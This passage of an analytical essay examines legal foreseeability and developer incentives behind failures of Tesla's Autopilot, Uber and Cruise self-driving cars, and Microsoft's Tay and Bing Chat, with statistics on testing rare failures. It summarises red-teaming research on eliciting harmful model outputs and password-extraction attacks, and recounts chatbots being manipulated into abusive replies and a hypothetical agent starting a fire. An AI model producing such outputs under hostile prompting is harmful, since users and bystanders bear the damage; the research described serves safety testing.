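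Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public on February 20, 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case-tracking page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending.

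The Chamber argues in its brief that the verdict judges a 2019 car by hindsight. Florida law requires juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made, and the Chamber says the plaintiffs named no car of that time that would have prevented the crash. Tesla had argued instead that no car had all the features the plaintiffs wanted. That argument is weaker, because the plaintiffs did not need all of them if one would have been enough.

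Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that courts should not award punitive damages when the maker followed industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. The first two points bear on whether Tesla was reckless, but the third has little bearing on whether it had a warning. If Tesla expected drivers to misuse Autopilot, it foresaw that misuse no matter how much the driver was to blame. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the underlying question of how far companies must go to make their products foolproof is an old one.

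### Why the Banner ruling went the other way

Banner's estate had sued Tesla over the Delray Beach crash for strict liability and negligence, and a trial judge let it add a claim for punitive damages. On February 26, 2025, five months before the Benavides trial, a Florida appeals court unanimously reversed that decision in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025). The court found that the record did not show that Tesla "knew, or reasonably should have known" that its features were "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". Judge Kuntz wrote that Autopilot was state-of-the-art, met all industry and regulatory standards and came with repeated warnings against misuse.

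The Florida court in Banner ruled only on punitive damages. It did not decide whether Autopilot was defective or whether Tesla had been negligent, so its ruling doesn't conflict with Tesla's $42.57 million share of the harm in Benavides. It might conflict with the $200 million in punitive damages, since the Delray Beach crash resembles Williston more closely than the Key Largo crash does.

For punitive damages, both courts required a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. That is much harder to prove than showing that a careful company would have acted on a warning. The word "likely" also raises the problem of the comparison class again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Autopilot causes one extra death per 100 million miles. A customer who drives 10,000 miles with it runs a risk of 1 in 10,000, which nobody would call likely. If all customers together drive a billion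 miles, Tesla should expect about ten extra deaths. But measured across all customers, almost any choice that makes a popular car slightly less safe is "likely" to kill somebody, so a court that reserves punitive damages for something close to manslaughter has good reason not to measure it that way.

Bloom gave two reasons for not following the Banner ruling. One was that the cases were at different stages: the Florida court was deciding whether the estate could add a claim, while she was deciding whether a claim could go to trial, on what she considered a fuller record. Tesla answers that the estate made its request after the two sides had exchanged evidence, and that a case too weak to pass the easier test for adding a claim must also fail the harder test for going to trial. The second argument holds only if the evidence in the two cases was equally strong.

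Bloom's other reason was that the evidence differed. She saw no sign that the Florida court had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it, or that Tesla could have fixed it. The cases differ less on Tesla's knowledge than she suggested, because Banner's estate had also cited federal warnings and eight similar incidents. They differ more clearly on whether Tesla could have done anything. Kuntz held that Tesla could not be legally to blame for leaving out features that nobody had yet developed and that it had never advertised. Bloom had an expert's report that Tesla already had the technology to keep Autopilot off Card Sound Road. That report looks right on this point, since Tesla's cars were already using maps to sort roads into types in 2016. So the two courts disagreed at least as much about whether a precaution was available as about whether Tesla had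 a warning.

Tesla could still win its appeal against the $200 million in punitive damages. Before the trial, Bloom relied on the NTSB's recommendation as evidence that Tesla was reckless, but the jury could not hear it. Tesla also argues that a federal court applying Florida law must follow Florida's appeals courts unless the state's supreme court would probably disagree with them. If the Eleventh Circuit accepts this, it could cancel the punitive damages without deciding whether the Key Largo crash was foreseeable.

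### Proposals for AI cases

Legal scholars expect the argument over levels of description to get worse with AI, because a developer can often truthfully say that nobody could have predicted exactly what its system did. Abungu gives the example of an AI agent that controls home appliances and turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, setting fire to something nearby. The developer could have foreseen that an agent in control of a house might injure someone, even though it did not foresee that the agent would do so by turning on the stove.

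Abungu's proposal covers personal injuries caused by agents that carry out many steps with little or no human supervision, so it would not apply to Autopilot. Courts would keep American negligence law as it is where it already favors injured people. When deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care at all, judges would treat it as foreseeable that such agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intended). But courts would still examine in detail whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote from its conduct. The owner of the burned house, for example, would have to show that a careful developer would have made the agent ask before turning on a stove.

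One objection is that a category this broad covers every developer of such agents, so foreseeability would no longer distinguish one from another. This is acceptable for the question of duty, because that step only establishes that the developer has to take some care. The lawyers will then have the same argument about levels of description at the later steps. Juries usually decide those steps, so hindsight bias may have more influence than it would if a judge dismissed the case early.

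The proposal's justification is more open to dispute. Abungu argues that AI is opaque and unpredictable because developers choose performance over systems that people can understand, and that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they created. But Abungu also reports that researchers still find large models extremely hard to interpret. If nobody knows how to build an equally capable system that people can understand, the developer's choice is whether to release the system and how much to let it do without supervision. That choice can still justify a duty of care, but it doesn't show that the developer could have predicted any particular injury.

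*The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 draft by Rane, argues that people cannot instinctively predict how an AI system will go wrong, because it often behaves unlike a person, while its creators could learn much more by testing but have little incentive to do so. Rane would have courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. A company could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of how its system behaves, having independent testers try it on a representative sample of its actual uses, and releasing data and code that others can check. Courts would also ask whether a person could override the system.

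Rane's rule has an advantage over asking only whether the company had a warning, because a company that hasn't tested would start at a disadvantage. If the rule were based only on notice, a company that never looks for problems would have fewer records for plaintiffs to use against it.

Rane's use of Benavides is less convincing. Rane says the jury was not persuaded by Tesla's attempt to blame the driver, McGee, but the jurors put two-thirds of the fault on him. McGee testified that he knew before the crash that the car would not stop at stop signs and that watching for them was his job, although he also believed it would brake for a parked car. Both he and Tesla could have foreseen some version of the accident, so a rule that treats foresight as mainly the developer's responsibility does little to help divide the blame between them.

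If taken literally, the presumption against using AI where it could seriously harm people would count against a driving system that reduced deaths overall but sometimes caused one. The independent tests that Rane proposes depend on a representative sample of actual uses, which a company can collect only after people start using the product. Before the launch, the testers would have to predict those uses themselves.

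## Could developers have listed the inputs in advance?

Developers cannot predict how people will use a product if that means listing every input. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different strings of 20 words. Even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, that would leave 10³⁶ messages to test. Self-driving cars pose the same problem, because every combination of vehicles, pedestrians, weather and light is a slightly different input. One of the three explanations for these failures is therefore that nobody could have listed the inputs in advance.

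People also keep inventing new inputs. Users who want to break a chatbot look for whatever its makers missed, and they change their approach when an attack fails. After Tay, Microsoft wrote that it could not fully predict misuse "without learning from mistakes".

For a language model, even a complete list of inputs would not be enough, because these models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same message differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models. One version of Meta's Llama gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording a request can also change the risk, so a developer learns little about a request by testing one wording once. When a request asked how to make someone feel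 inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about 5 in a trillion, but it was 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst of 25 rewordings.

### What a clean test can prove

In practice, developers test a sample of inputs and hope that the rest are similar. Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction p of sessions, and testers run n sessions that are representative of real use. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. For large n it is about

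p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 clean sessions, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which means 1,000 failures in a million sessions. Getting the bound down to one in a million would take three million clean sessions, and the developer would have to start again after any update that might change the chatbot's behavior.

The rule also fails if the tests leave out part of real use. Suppose 1% of sessions are long, and the chatbot misbehaves in half of those but never in short ones. Testers who run only short sessions will never see a failure. After 3,000 sessions they will put the upper bound at 1,000 failures per million sessions, and after 300,000 they will put it at 10 per million, although the true rate is 5,000 per million. Running more short sessions makes them more confident without giving them any information about long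 ones.

### Classes instead of instances

The same example shows the limits of the argument from impossibility. If the testers run just 300 long sessions, they will almost certainly find the problem in the first ten. If none of the 300 fail, at most about 1% of long sessions fail, which is 100 failures per million sessions overall. The testers only have to realize that some sessions will be long, not guess what anyone will say in them.

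Developers can find many classes of input by asking who might use the product, for what purpose and for how long, without having to imagine specific messages. For a public chatbot, the answers include hostile users, bored users, people in distress and people who stay for hours.

Sometimes a developer doesn't even need to list classes of inputs, because it can decide what the product will accept and block everything else. Microsoft's cap on exchanges worked this way, and a rule that Autopilot runs only on roads without cross traffic would too. But an open-ended product loses much of its value if it accepts only what its developers have tested.

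Inputs are also hard to list because classes combine. Twenty yes-or-no features of a conversation, such as whether it is long or whether the user is angry, allow 1,048,576 combinations. But they form only 190 pairs, which a team can test. ChatGPT's weakness with distressed users in long conversations involved one such pair.

A more serious objection is that the right classes of inputs may be obvious only in hindsight. "Long conversations" is easy to name now that Bing Chat's failures are well known. Developers therefore need a method for finding classes before anything goes wrong, and engineers in older industries have one.

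### How carmakers sort scenarios

In a hazard analysis, engineers identify the dangerous things a system could do, such as failing to brake for a person in the road, and then work backward to the conditions that could cause them. NASA did something similar in 1982 when it identified the shuttle's O-rings as a critical part.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, is the international standard that applies this approach to driving systems, including driver assistance. It deals with dangers that arise although no part has broken, either because the specification left something out or because the sensors and software are not good enough. A supermarket door that stays shut for a toddler has this kind of weakness. Engineers call the circumstances that expose it triggering conditions, and they sort scenarios into four areas:

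| Area | Scenarios | What developers do about them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known and safe | Keep the evidence that the system handles them |
| 2 | Known and hazardous | Change the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown and hazardous | Search for them and estimate the risk from those still missing |
| 4 | Unknown and safe | Nothing, though testing may turn some of them up |

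Scenarios move between areas as engineers learn about them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that generates difficult scenes, such as narrow or cluttered passages, and runs navigation software through them in a simulator. If the software breaks a safety limit, the tool has found a scenario from area 3. Once recorded, the scenario belongs in area 2, and engineers try to move it to area 1 by fixing the weakness.

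Developers do not have to eliminate every unknown, unsafe scenario (area 3). ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarizes the goal as safe behavior in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must also set up a way to monitor the system in use. The engineers who wrote the standard evidently assumed that no list would be complete and expected developers to limit the risk from whatever was missing.

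Estimating that risk is the hard part. The 2021 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* suggests using traffic statistics to set an acceptable rate, such as one accident in a given number of kilometers. By the 3/n rule, a car would have to drive three times that distance without an accident to show with 95% confidence that it meets the target. For a target of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, that would be 300 million miles of representative driving.

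The draft also separates foreseeable misuse, which the standard covers, from abuse, which it does not. A driver who stops paying attention while using a Level 2 system is an example of foreseeable misuse, while fooling the steering-wheel sensor with a fake hand is abuse. Long personal conversations with Bing Chat would then count as foreseeable misuse at most, but the attack on Tay would be abuse. A chatbot company that copied the carmakers' method would have to extend it to cover hostile users.

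ISO published the final standard in June 2022, after Tay and both Florida Autopilot crashes, so it would be unfair to blame Microsoft or Tesla for not following it. But the standard shows that developers can plan for inputs they haven't listed. Two crashes of self-driving cars show how important it is that developers use what they already know.

### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed,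 the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Uber could have listed people crossing between intersections as a class of input in advance. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operators who sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary had occasionally met such people. Uber trained its operators for these encounters but did not account for them in the design of its software. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

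Unlike Tesla, Uber restricted self-driving to one class of roads, the routes it had mapped in advance. This excluded unfamiliar roads, but the cars could still encounter people crossing the street. Such a limit reduces the number of inputs a developer has to consider, but the developer still has to handle all those that remain.

Several precautions could have helped even if nobody at Uber had ever thought of jaywalking. If the software had kept an object's earlier positions when it changed the classification, it could have tracked objects it had trouble classifying. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber's software delayed braking for a full second after it detected an emergency, in case of a false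 alarm. It was also not designed to brake hard if that would only soften the impact.

Uber relied on the operator to make up for these weaknesses. She was streaming a video on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The agency also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

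After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's tracking history and allow for jaywalkers. In a simulation of the same crash, the September 2018 version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber knew by then which scenario it had to fix, so the simulation shows that a repair was possible within six months but is weak evidence of how the new software would handle other surprises.

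### A pedestrian thrown into the car's path

The crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, was much stranger. A Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped on top of her. It then pulled over toward the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

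*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. Cruise's staff told investigators that it was impractical to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical". This is fair as a description of the exact sequence, which few people would have put on a list of scenarios. Nothing in Koopman's account suggests that Cruise's cars had encountered it before, whereas Uber's operators had encountered jaywalkers.

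But the sequence consists of more ordinary parts, such as a person suddenly entering the car's lane. The woman did so 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Cruise's consultants calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had braked as she entered, but it sped up slightly instead. About two seconds before she entered the lane, the robotaxi's camera had also recorded the Nissan hitting her, but the software did not treat this as a danger.

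The dragging was easier to foresee than the first impact, because any car that hits a pedestrian may end up on top of the person. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise could have programmed it to stay put after any collision until a remote operator had looked at the scene. This would have prevented the dragging even if no one had foreseen the Nissan's role in the crash. Stationary robotaxis do block traffic, which people in San Francisco had already complained about, but Koopman thinks a brief wait is justified anyway.

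Koopman wrote this knowing what had happened, and so may overestimate how predictable the first impact was. Hindsight is less of a problem for the argument that the car should have stayed where it was, because that argument does not depend on how often one car throws a pedestrian in front of another. Koopman also concludes more generally that developers should not let their own sense of which scenarios are reasonable override methodical safety engineering. In ISO's terms, jaywalking was a known hazardous scenario (area 2) that Uber's designers treated as if it did not exist. Cruise's crash as a whole was an unknown hazardous scenario (area 3), but developers could have listed a person under the car after a collision in advance.

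### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

Since 2025, researchers have been trying to learn more from each test of a language model. A tester normally records only whether the model misbehaved. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also measured how close it came, by estimating the probability p that a given message would produce the bad behavior. They converted each probability into a score,

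ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. They found that the highest scores tend to follow a pattern. Each time the number of messages grows tenfold, the score of the riskiest message rises by roughly the same amount. Researchers can therefore fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to a much larger number of messages. Engineers use similar mathematics to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

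A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this is useful:

| Number of messages | Score of the riskiest message | Its chance of causing the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −1 | 7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 69% |

A tester who read one answer to each of the 1,000 messages would probably see nothing wrong. According to the forecast, 100,000 messages will probably include one that usually causes the behavior.

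The method worked fairly well on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 messages to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, they underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time. Those errors matter most because a developer who gets a forecast that is too low may release a dangerous model.

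To estimate the probabilities, developers may have to generate thousands of answers to a single message before a rare one appears. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers by altering a copy of the model so that it misbehaved more often, then correcting the results for the alteration. But their method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside testers usually lack, and they tried it only on single questions. They suggest simulating users to extend it to whole conversations, where Bing Chat and ChatGPT had trouble.

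The most important limit is that a forecast covers only the kinds of input in the test. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test messages and the later ones came from the same mix, and did not study what happens if they don't. Schwarzer and Niekum studied that case in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They point out that testing a model on common inputs may reveal almost nothing about how it behaves on rare ones. When they tried the method on real messages marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models they tested. A forecast based on short sessions with Bing Chat could also have underestimated the risk.

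Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. In their game, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the messages were a rare and especially effective type of attack. A test of 44 messages usually contained no such attack, while a simulated release with 891 messages usually contained at least one. They then trained the model so that small tests would better predict its worst failures, which cut the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60. But the training data included the rare attack, so somebody had to know about that type of attack, or collect examples of it, before the training could help.

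None of these methods existed when Microsoft released Tay and Bing Chat, so the company cannot be faulted for not using them. They would have made it easier to test a class of inputs that Microsoft had already thought of, but would not have identified the classes it had missed.

### Staged release and who pays for it

The remaining way to find unlisted inputs is to let real users supply them, starting with a small group. In a made-up example, a chatbot fails in one of every 10,000 sessions because of an input nobody thought of. If the developer opens it to everyone and people start a million sessions on the first day, about 100 of them will fail. If the developer first allows only 30,000 sessions, it should expect about three failures and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can then fix the problem before most people use the product.

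This is the best version of Microsoft's claim that developers have to learn from mistakes. In the same statement, the company wrote that doing AI right means trying it with many people, "often in public forums", and improving "step by step". But Microsoft took a very large step with Tay, from user studies to the whole of Twitter. It could have started with a few thousand people who had agreed to talk to the bot, and kept the replies private.

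A small first stage can still miss problems. Pranksters who want an audience may ignore a private trial, so Microsoft would also have had to recruit people to attack Tay. Jones and colleagues note that trial data do not account for changes over time, and that users may adapt once they know the model. Someone who can act on the reports also has to read them, and apparently no such person read Gupta's complaint about Sydney.

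People in an early stage of a release risk harm so that the company and later users benefit. With a chatbot, this may be acceptable if they know they are testing an unfinished product, can stop at any time and risk little more than an unpleasant conversation. Some of Microsoft's testers in India did not know which model they were talking to. Someone in a mental health crisis also risks much more than an unpleasant conversation.

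On public roads, many of the people at risk are not users. Uber's test drives were an early stage too, and Herzberg had not agreed to take part in them. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test, and the NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. Since bystanders can't opt out, the developer owes them a safeguard that works even when the software encounters something new. Uber's safeguard was supposed to be the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos that would have shown whether operators were watching the road.

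Releasing a product in stages protects people only if the developer is willing to go back a stage when something goes wrong. Cruise had moved to a later stage by removing the human safety driver. Koopman argues that it did so too early, and that repeated interference with emergency crews had already given ample warning. After a robotaxi carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck in August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to reduce its operations. After the October crash, Cruise's chief executive called it an extremely rare event and kept the fleet running. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise later reported that one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed the dragging.

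If statistical proof of safety requires hundreds of millions of miles without a fatal crash, waiting for it before removing the safety driver would take too long. But a developer can learn much sooner from the times a safety driver has to take over. These are far more common than deaths, and each one can reveal, without anyone getting hurt, an input missing from the list.

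## Did developers lack foresight or a reason to act?

Developers could have identified hostile users, long conversations and crossing traffic in advance as types of input. If they failed to prepare for them, either they did not expect them or they had too little reason to act. Better tests and better reports from users would address a lack of foresight, but a company with too little reason to act will ignore even good reports until someone penalizes it for doing so.

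### How companies respond to warnings

A company that had not seen a danger would probably act soon after getting clear notice of it, even if nobody threatened the company. A company that already knew about the danger but had too little reason to act would learn nothing new from the notice, so it would probably act only once a regulator, a court or its customers penalized it.

In a public scandal, a company learns of a problem and gains a reason to fix it at the same time. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day and capped Bing Chat's sessions within ten days, but a company that had not known about the problems would have done the same as one that had known and not cared. The most useful evidence comes from warnings that the company could ignore without harm to itself.

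| Event | Did it inform the company? | Did it impose a cost? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's abusive posts, 2016 | Yes | Yes, a scandal | Took Tay offline in about 16 hours |
| OpenAI's advice to go slowly, before February 2023 | In general terms | No | Launched Bing Chat as a limited preview |
| Bing Chat's hostile replies, February 2023 | Yes | Yes, a scandal | Capped sessions in ten days |
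| Williston crash, 2016 | Yes | Yes, publicity and a federal investigation | Tightened Autopilot's warnings within five months |
| NTSB recommendations, 2017 | Yes | No, they were not binding | Set no road limit and had not replied by October 2021 |
| NHTSA's second investigation, 2021 to 2023 | Partly | Yes, a threat of a forced recall | Recalled the cars to strengthen the warnings |

Microsoft and Tesla each received a warning they could ignore without penalty, and neither did everything the warning called for. This favors the incentive explanation, though not decisively. OpenAI's advice to Microsoft was vague, and Microsoft could say that a limited preview was its way of going slowly. Tesla could point out that NHTSA, which can order a recall, had found no defect eight months before the NTSB made its recommendations.

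Tesla had presumably seen much of the crash data behind its 2023 recall before NHTSA did, so the agency's investigation mainly added the power to compel a recall.

### When others bear the harm

Under the Hand formula, a precaution is due when its burden is less than the probability of harm times its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a launch costs $10 million and would prevent a failure that does $50 million of harm. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above

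$10 million ÷ $50 million = 20%.

But suppose the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, and users and strangers bear the rest. A failure then costs the developer $5 million, which is less than the cost of waiting. Its managers would have a financial reason to release the product even if they were certain it would fail.

The result is different for a cheap precaution, such as a simple filter:

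| Precaution (invented figures) | Cost | Worthwhile for everyone together if the chance of failure exceeds | Worthwhile for a developer that bears a tenth of the harm if it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch | $10 million | 20% | Never |
| Add a simple filter | $500,000 | 1% | 10% |

Even a selfish developer will pay for a cheap filter if it thinks failure is fairly likely. So a company that leaves out a very cheap precaution has probably misjudged the danger, unless the precaution had some hidden drawback.

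Lack of foresight explains Tay better than lack of a reason to act. Blocking copied messages would have taken little effort, and the experiment's failure mainly damaged Microsoft's own reputation. If the people in charge had expected strangers to make the bot praise Hitler within hours, they would have had a strong reason to prevent it.

Competition makes waiting more expensive for the developer. If a rival would take customers worth another $30 million during the delay, waiting costs $40 million in total. Even a developer that bears all the harm would then save money by waiting only if the chance of failure is above 80%. But most of those customers would get a similar product from the rival, so society loses much less than $40 million. A company in a race can therefore make a decision that is sensible for its shareholders but bad for everyone else.

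### The race to launch Bing Chat

On the day Bing Chat launched, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today" and that Microsoft would move fast, according to Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before and was holding an event the day after.

Microsoft also had less to lose than Google, which dominated the very profitable search business. Nadella told the journalist Joanna Stern that "all I need is a few more users", whereas Google had to keep all of its users and its profit margin. In another interview, he said he hoped Google would respond and wanted people to know "that we made them dance". The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* concludes that the launch was obviously about money.

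Microsoft was also competing with its own partner, OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT while Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing. Some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing, and some employees worried that ChatGPT was stealing Bing's "thunder". These details come from a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, as summarized in an Ars Technica article republished by HKCERT, a computer-security center in Hong Kong.

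Microsoft denied being careless. Nadella told Wired that the company had not launched on the day he first saw GPT-4, because it had to build "a safety harness" first. But he added, as his colleagues Scott and Mehdi had, that laboratory work was not enough. A Microsoft spokesperson also said the company launched because half of all web searches go unanswered, a reason unrelated to rivals.

Nadella's remarks show that Microsoft wanted to move fast, but not that anyone there knowingly accepted a danger for the sake of speed, since executives tend to talk about winning when they launch a product. Competition explains only part of what went wrong. It gave Microsoft a reason not to wait, but adding a cap on session length would hardly have delayed the launch. Microsoft may have feared that a capped chatbot would look worse than ChatGPT, but no public record shows that anyone proposed or rejected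 a cap before the launch.

Google's behavior is better evidence that incentives mattered. It had built a chatbot like ChatGPT before OpenAI did but kept it internal. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, said the model was not always accurate by the standards of search and had some safety issues, according to Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026). In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, Google's chief executive issued a "code red" directive to focus on such products. By March 2023, Google was letting a limited number of people use Bard, as *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War* reports.

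Language models had not become reliable in those few months, but Google now had much more to lose by waiting. The comparison is imperfect because Google may have improved its model in the meantime, and it did restrict access at first. Dean was also looking back from 2026, and attributing Google's lost lead to caution reflects well on the company.

### Tesla's sales

Lawyers for crash victims accuse Tesla of putting sales ahead of safety. According to Kuntz, the estate of Jeremy Banner, who died at Delray Beach, alleged that Tesla misled the public about Autopilot for financial gain, to win market share and to avoid bankruptcy. At the Benavides trial, a lawyer for the plaintiffs asked the safety expert Missy Cummings why Tesla had not kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads. "I believe they were using that as a way to sell more cars," she answered, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed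 to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*.

Before the trial, Judge Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla acted recklessly "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit" (quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial*).

None of this is direct evidence of a motive. The estate was making an allegation, Cummings was giving an opinion about decisions she took no part in, and Bloom was ruling on what a jury could conclude. But Tesla was under financial pressure. Musk later wrote on Twitter that the company came within about a month of bankruptcy while increasing Model 3 production between mid-2017 and mid-2019. Tesla received the NTSB's recommendations, and Banner died, during that period.

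Lack of foresight is a poor explanation for the missing road limit. Before using Autosteer for the first time, drivers had to accept a message saying it was designed for highways with "no cross-traffic". In 2023 Reid Scott, the trial judge in the Banner case, wrote that one could reasonably conclude that Musk and Tesla's engineers were "acutely aware" of Autopilot's failure to detect cross traffic (Reuters' *Judge finds evidence that Tesla, Musk knew about Autopilot defect* (2023)). The appeals court reversed his order on punitive damages because it saw no evidence that Tesla knew death or serious injury was likely, but Tesla could still have known about the weakness.

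Tesla denies that it exaggerated what Autopilot could do. Its lawyers at Quinn Emanuel call the disputed statements "aspirational" and say they have since proven true. That defense is hard to accept for a video Tesla published in 2016. The caption said in the present tense that "the car is driving itself", and a senior Tesla engineer later conceded that the company had staged the video.

Tesla's better answer is that a road limit would have made its customers less safe. It wrote in 2023 that Autopilot, used properly, has "safety benefits on all road classes" and that customers are safer when they can decide where to turn it on. Musk's optimism may have been sincere. Marquette University Law School quotes a prediction that "having a human intervene will decrease safety" before long, and someone who believed that would see little point in restricting the system. If Tesla's managers thought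 this way in 2017, they disagreed with the NTSB's warning rather than missing it or ignoring it for money.

Whether they were right depends on crash rates for each type of road. Tesla is much better placed than outsiders to calculate these, and publishing them would be an easy way to prove its point. At least one competitor, General Motors, restricted its system to mapped freeways when it introduced Super Cruise in 2017, so a carmaker could sell driver assistance with a road limit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that such limits were not industry custom in 2019, which may be true even though General Motors had one.

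### Warnings that stay inside an organization

Sociologists who study disasters have found that organizations often have the necessary information but never get it to the people who need it. Neither a lack of foresight nor a lack of reason to act accounts for this, because both explanations treat a company as one person who either knew about the danger or did not.

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Barry Turner examined British accident inquiries and found that a disaster usually follows an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which warning signs accumulate without anyone putting them together. Different people hold different pieces of the information, and officials dismiss complaints from outsiders and focus on a more familiar danger. One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people. Local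 people had complained about the danger beforehand.

The complaint from India about Sydney fits this pattern well, since an outsider made it and the support agent who received it did not know what Sydney was. A second user, who tried the chatbot from mid-December 2022 to early January 2023, reported similar abuse in the same thread. Microsoft "knew", as The Decoder's headline put it, only in the sense that the posts were on its website.

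Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is harder to reconcile with the incentive explanation. Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had largely followed safety rules, though she had initially suspected them of breaking the rules to keep to their schedule. Whenever a shuttle returned safely with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers judged the damage an acceptable risk, which made it easier to accept more damage on the next flight. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Schedule pressure mattered, but mostly by shaping what everyone regarded as normal, so nobody had to decide to risk lives to stay on schedule.

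Something similar may have happened with language models. People who worked on them had seen bizarre output for years, and it had seldom done serious harm. When OpenAI warned Microsoft that Bing Chat might produce more of it, Microsoft's managers may have thought this was normal for the technology and saw no reason to delay the launch. This is a guess, but it could explain their decision without assuming that anyone was ignorant or greedy.

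The partnership between the two companies created another barrier. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire, so the people who best understood the model worked for a different company from those who decided on the product. Just after the launch, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Stratechery that he had once imagined handing over a finished model and never thinking about it again, but that in practice the companies had to work closely together at every step.

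That cooperation did not always include safety reviews. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting by Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but board member Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In 2026 a former OpenAI employee, Campbell, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that the model in the unreviewed India test was not a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed safety processes that people reliably follow, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

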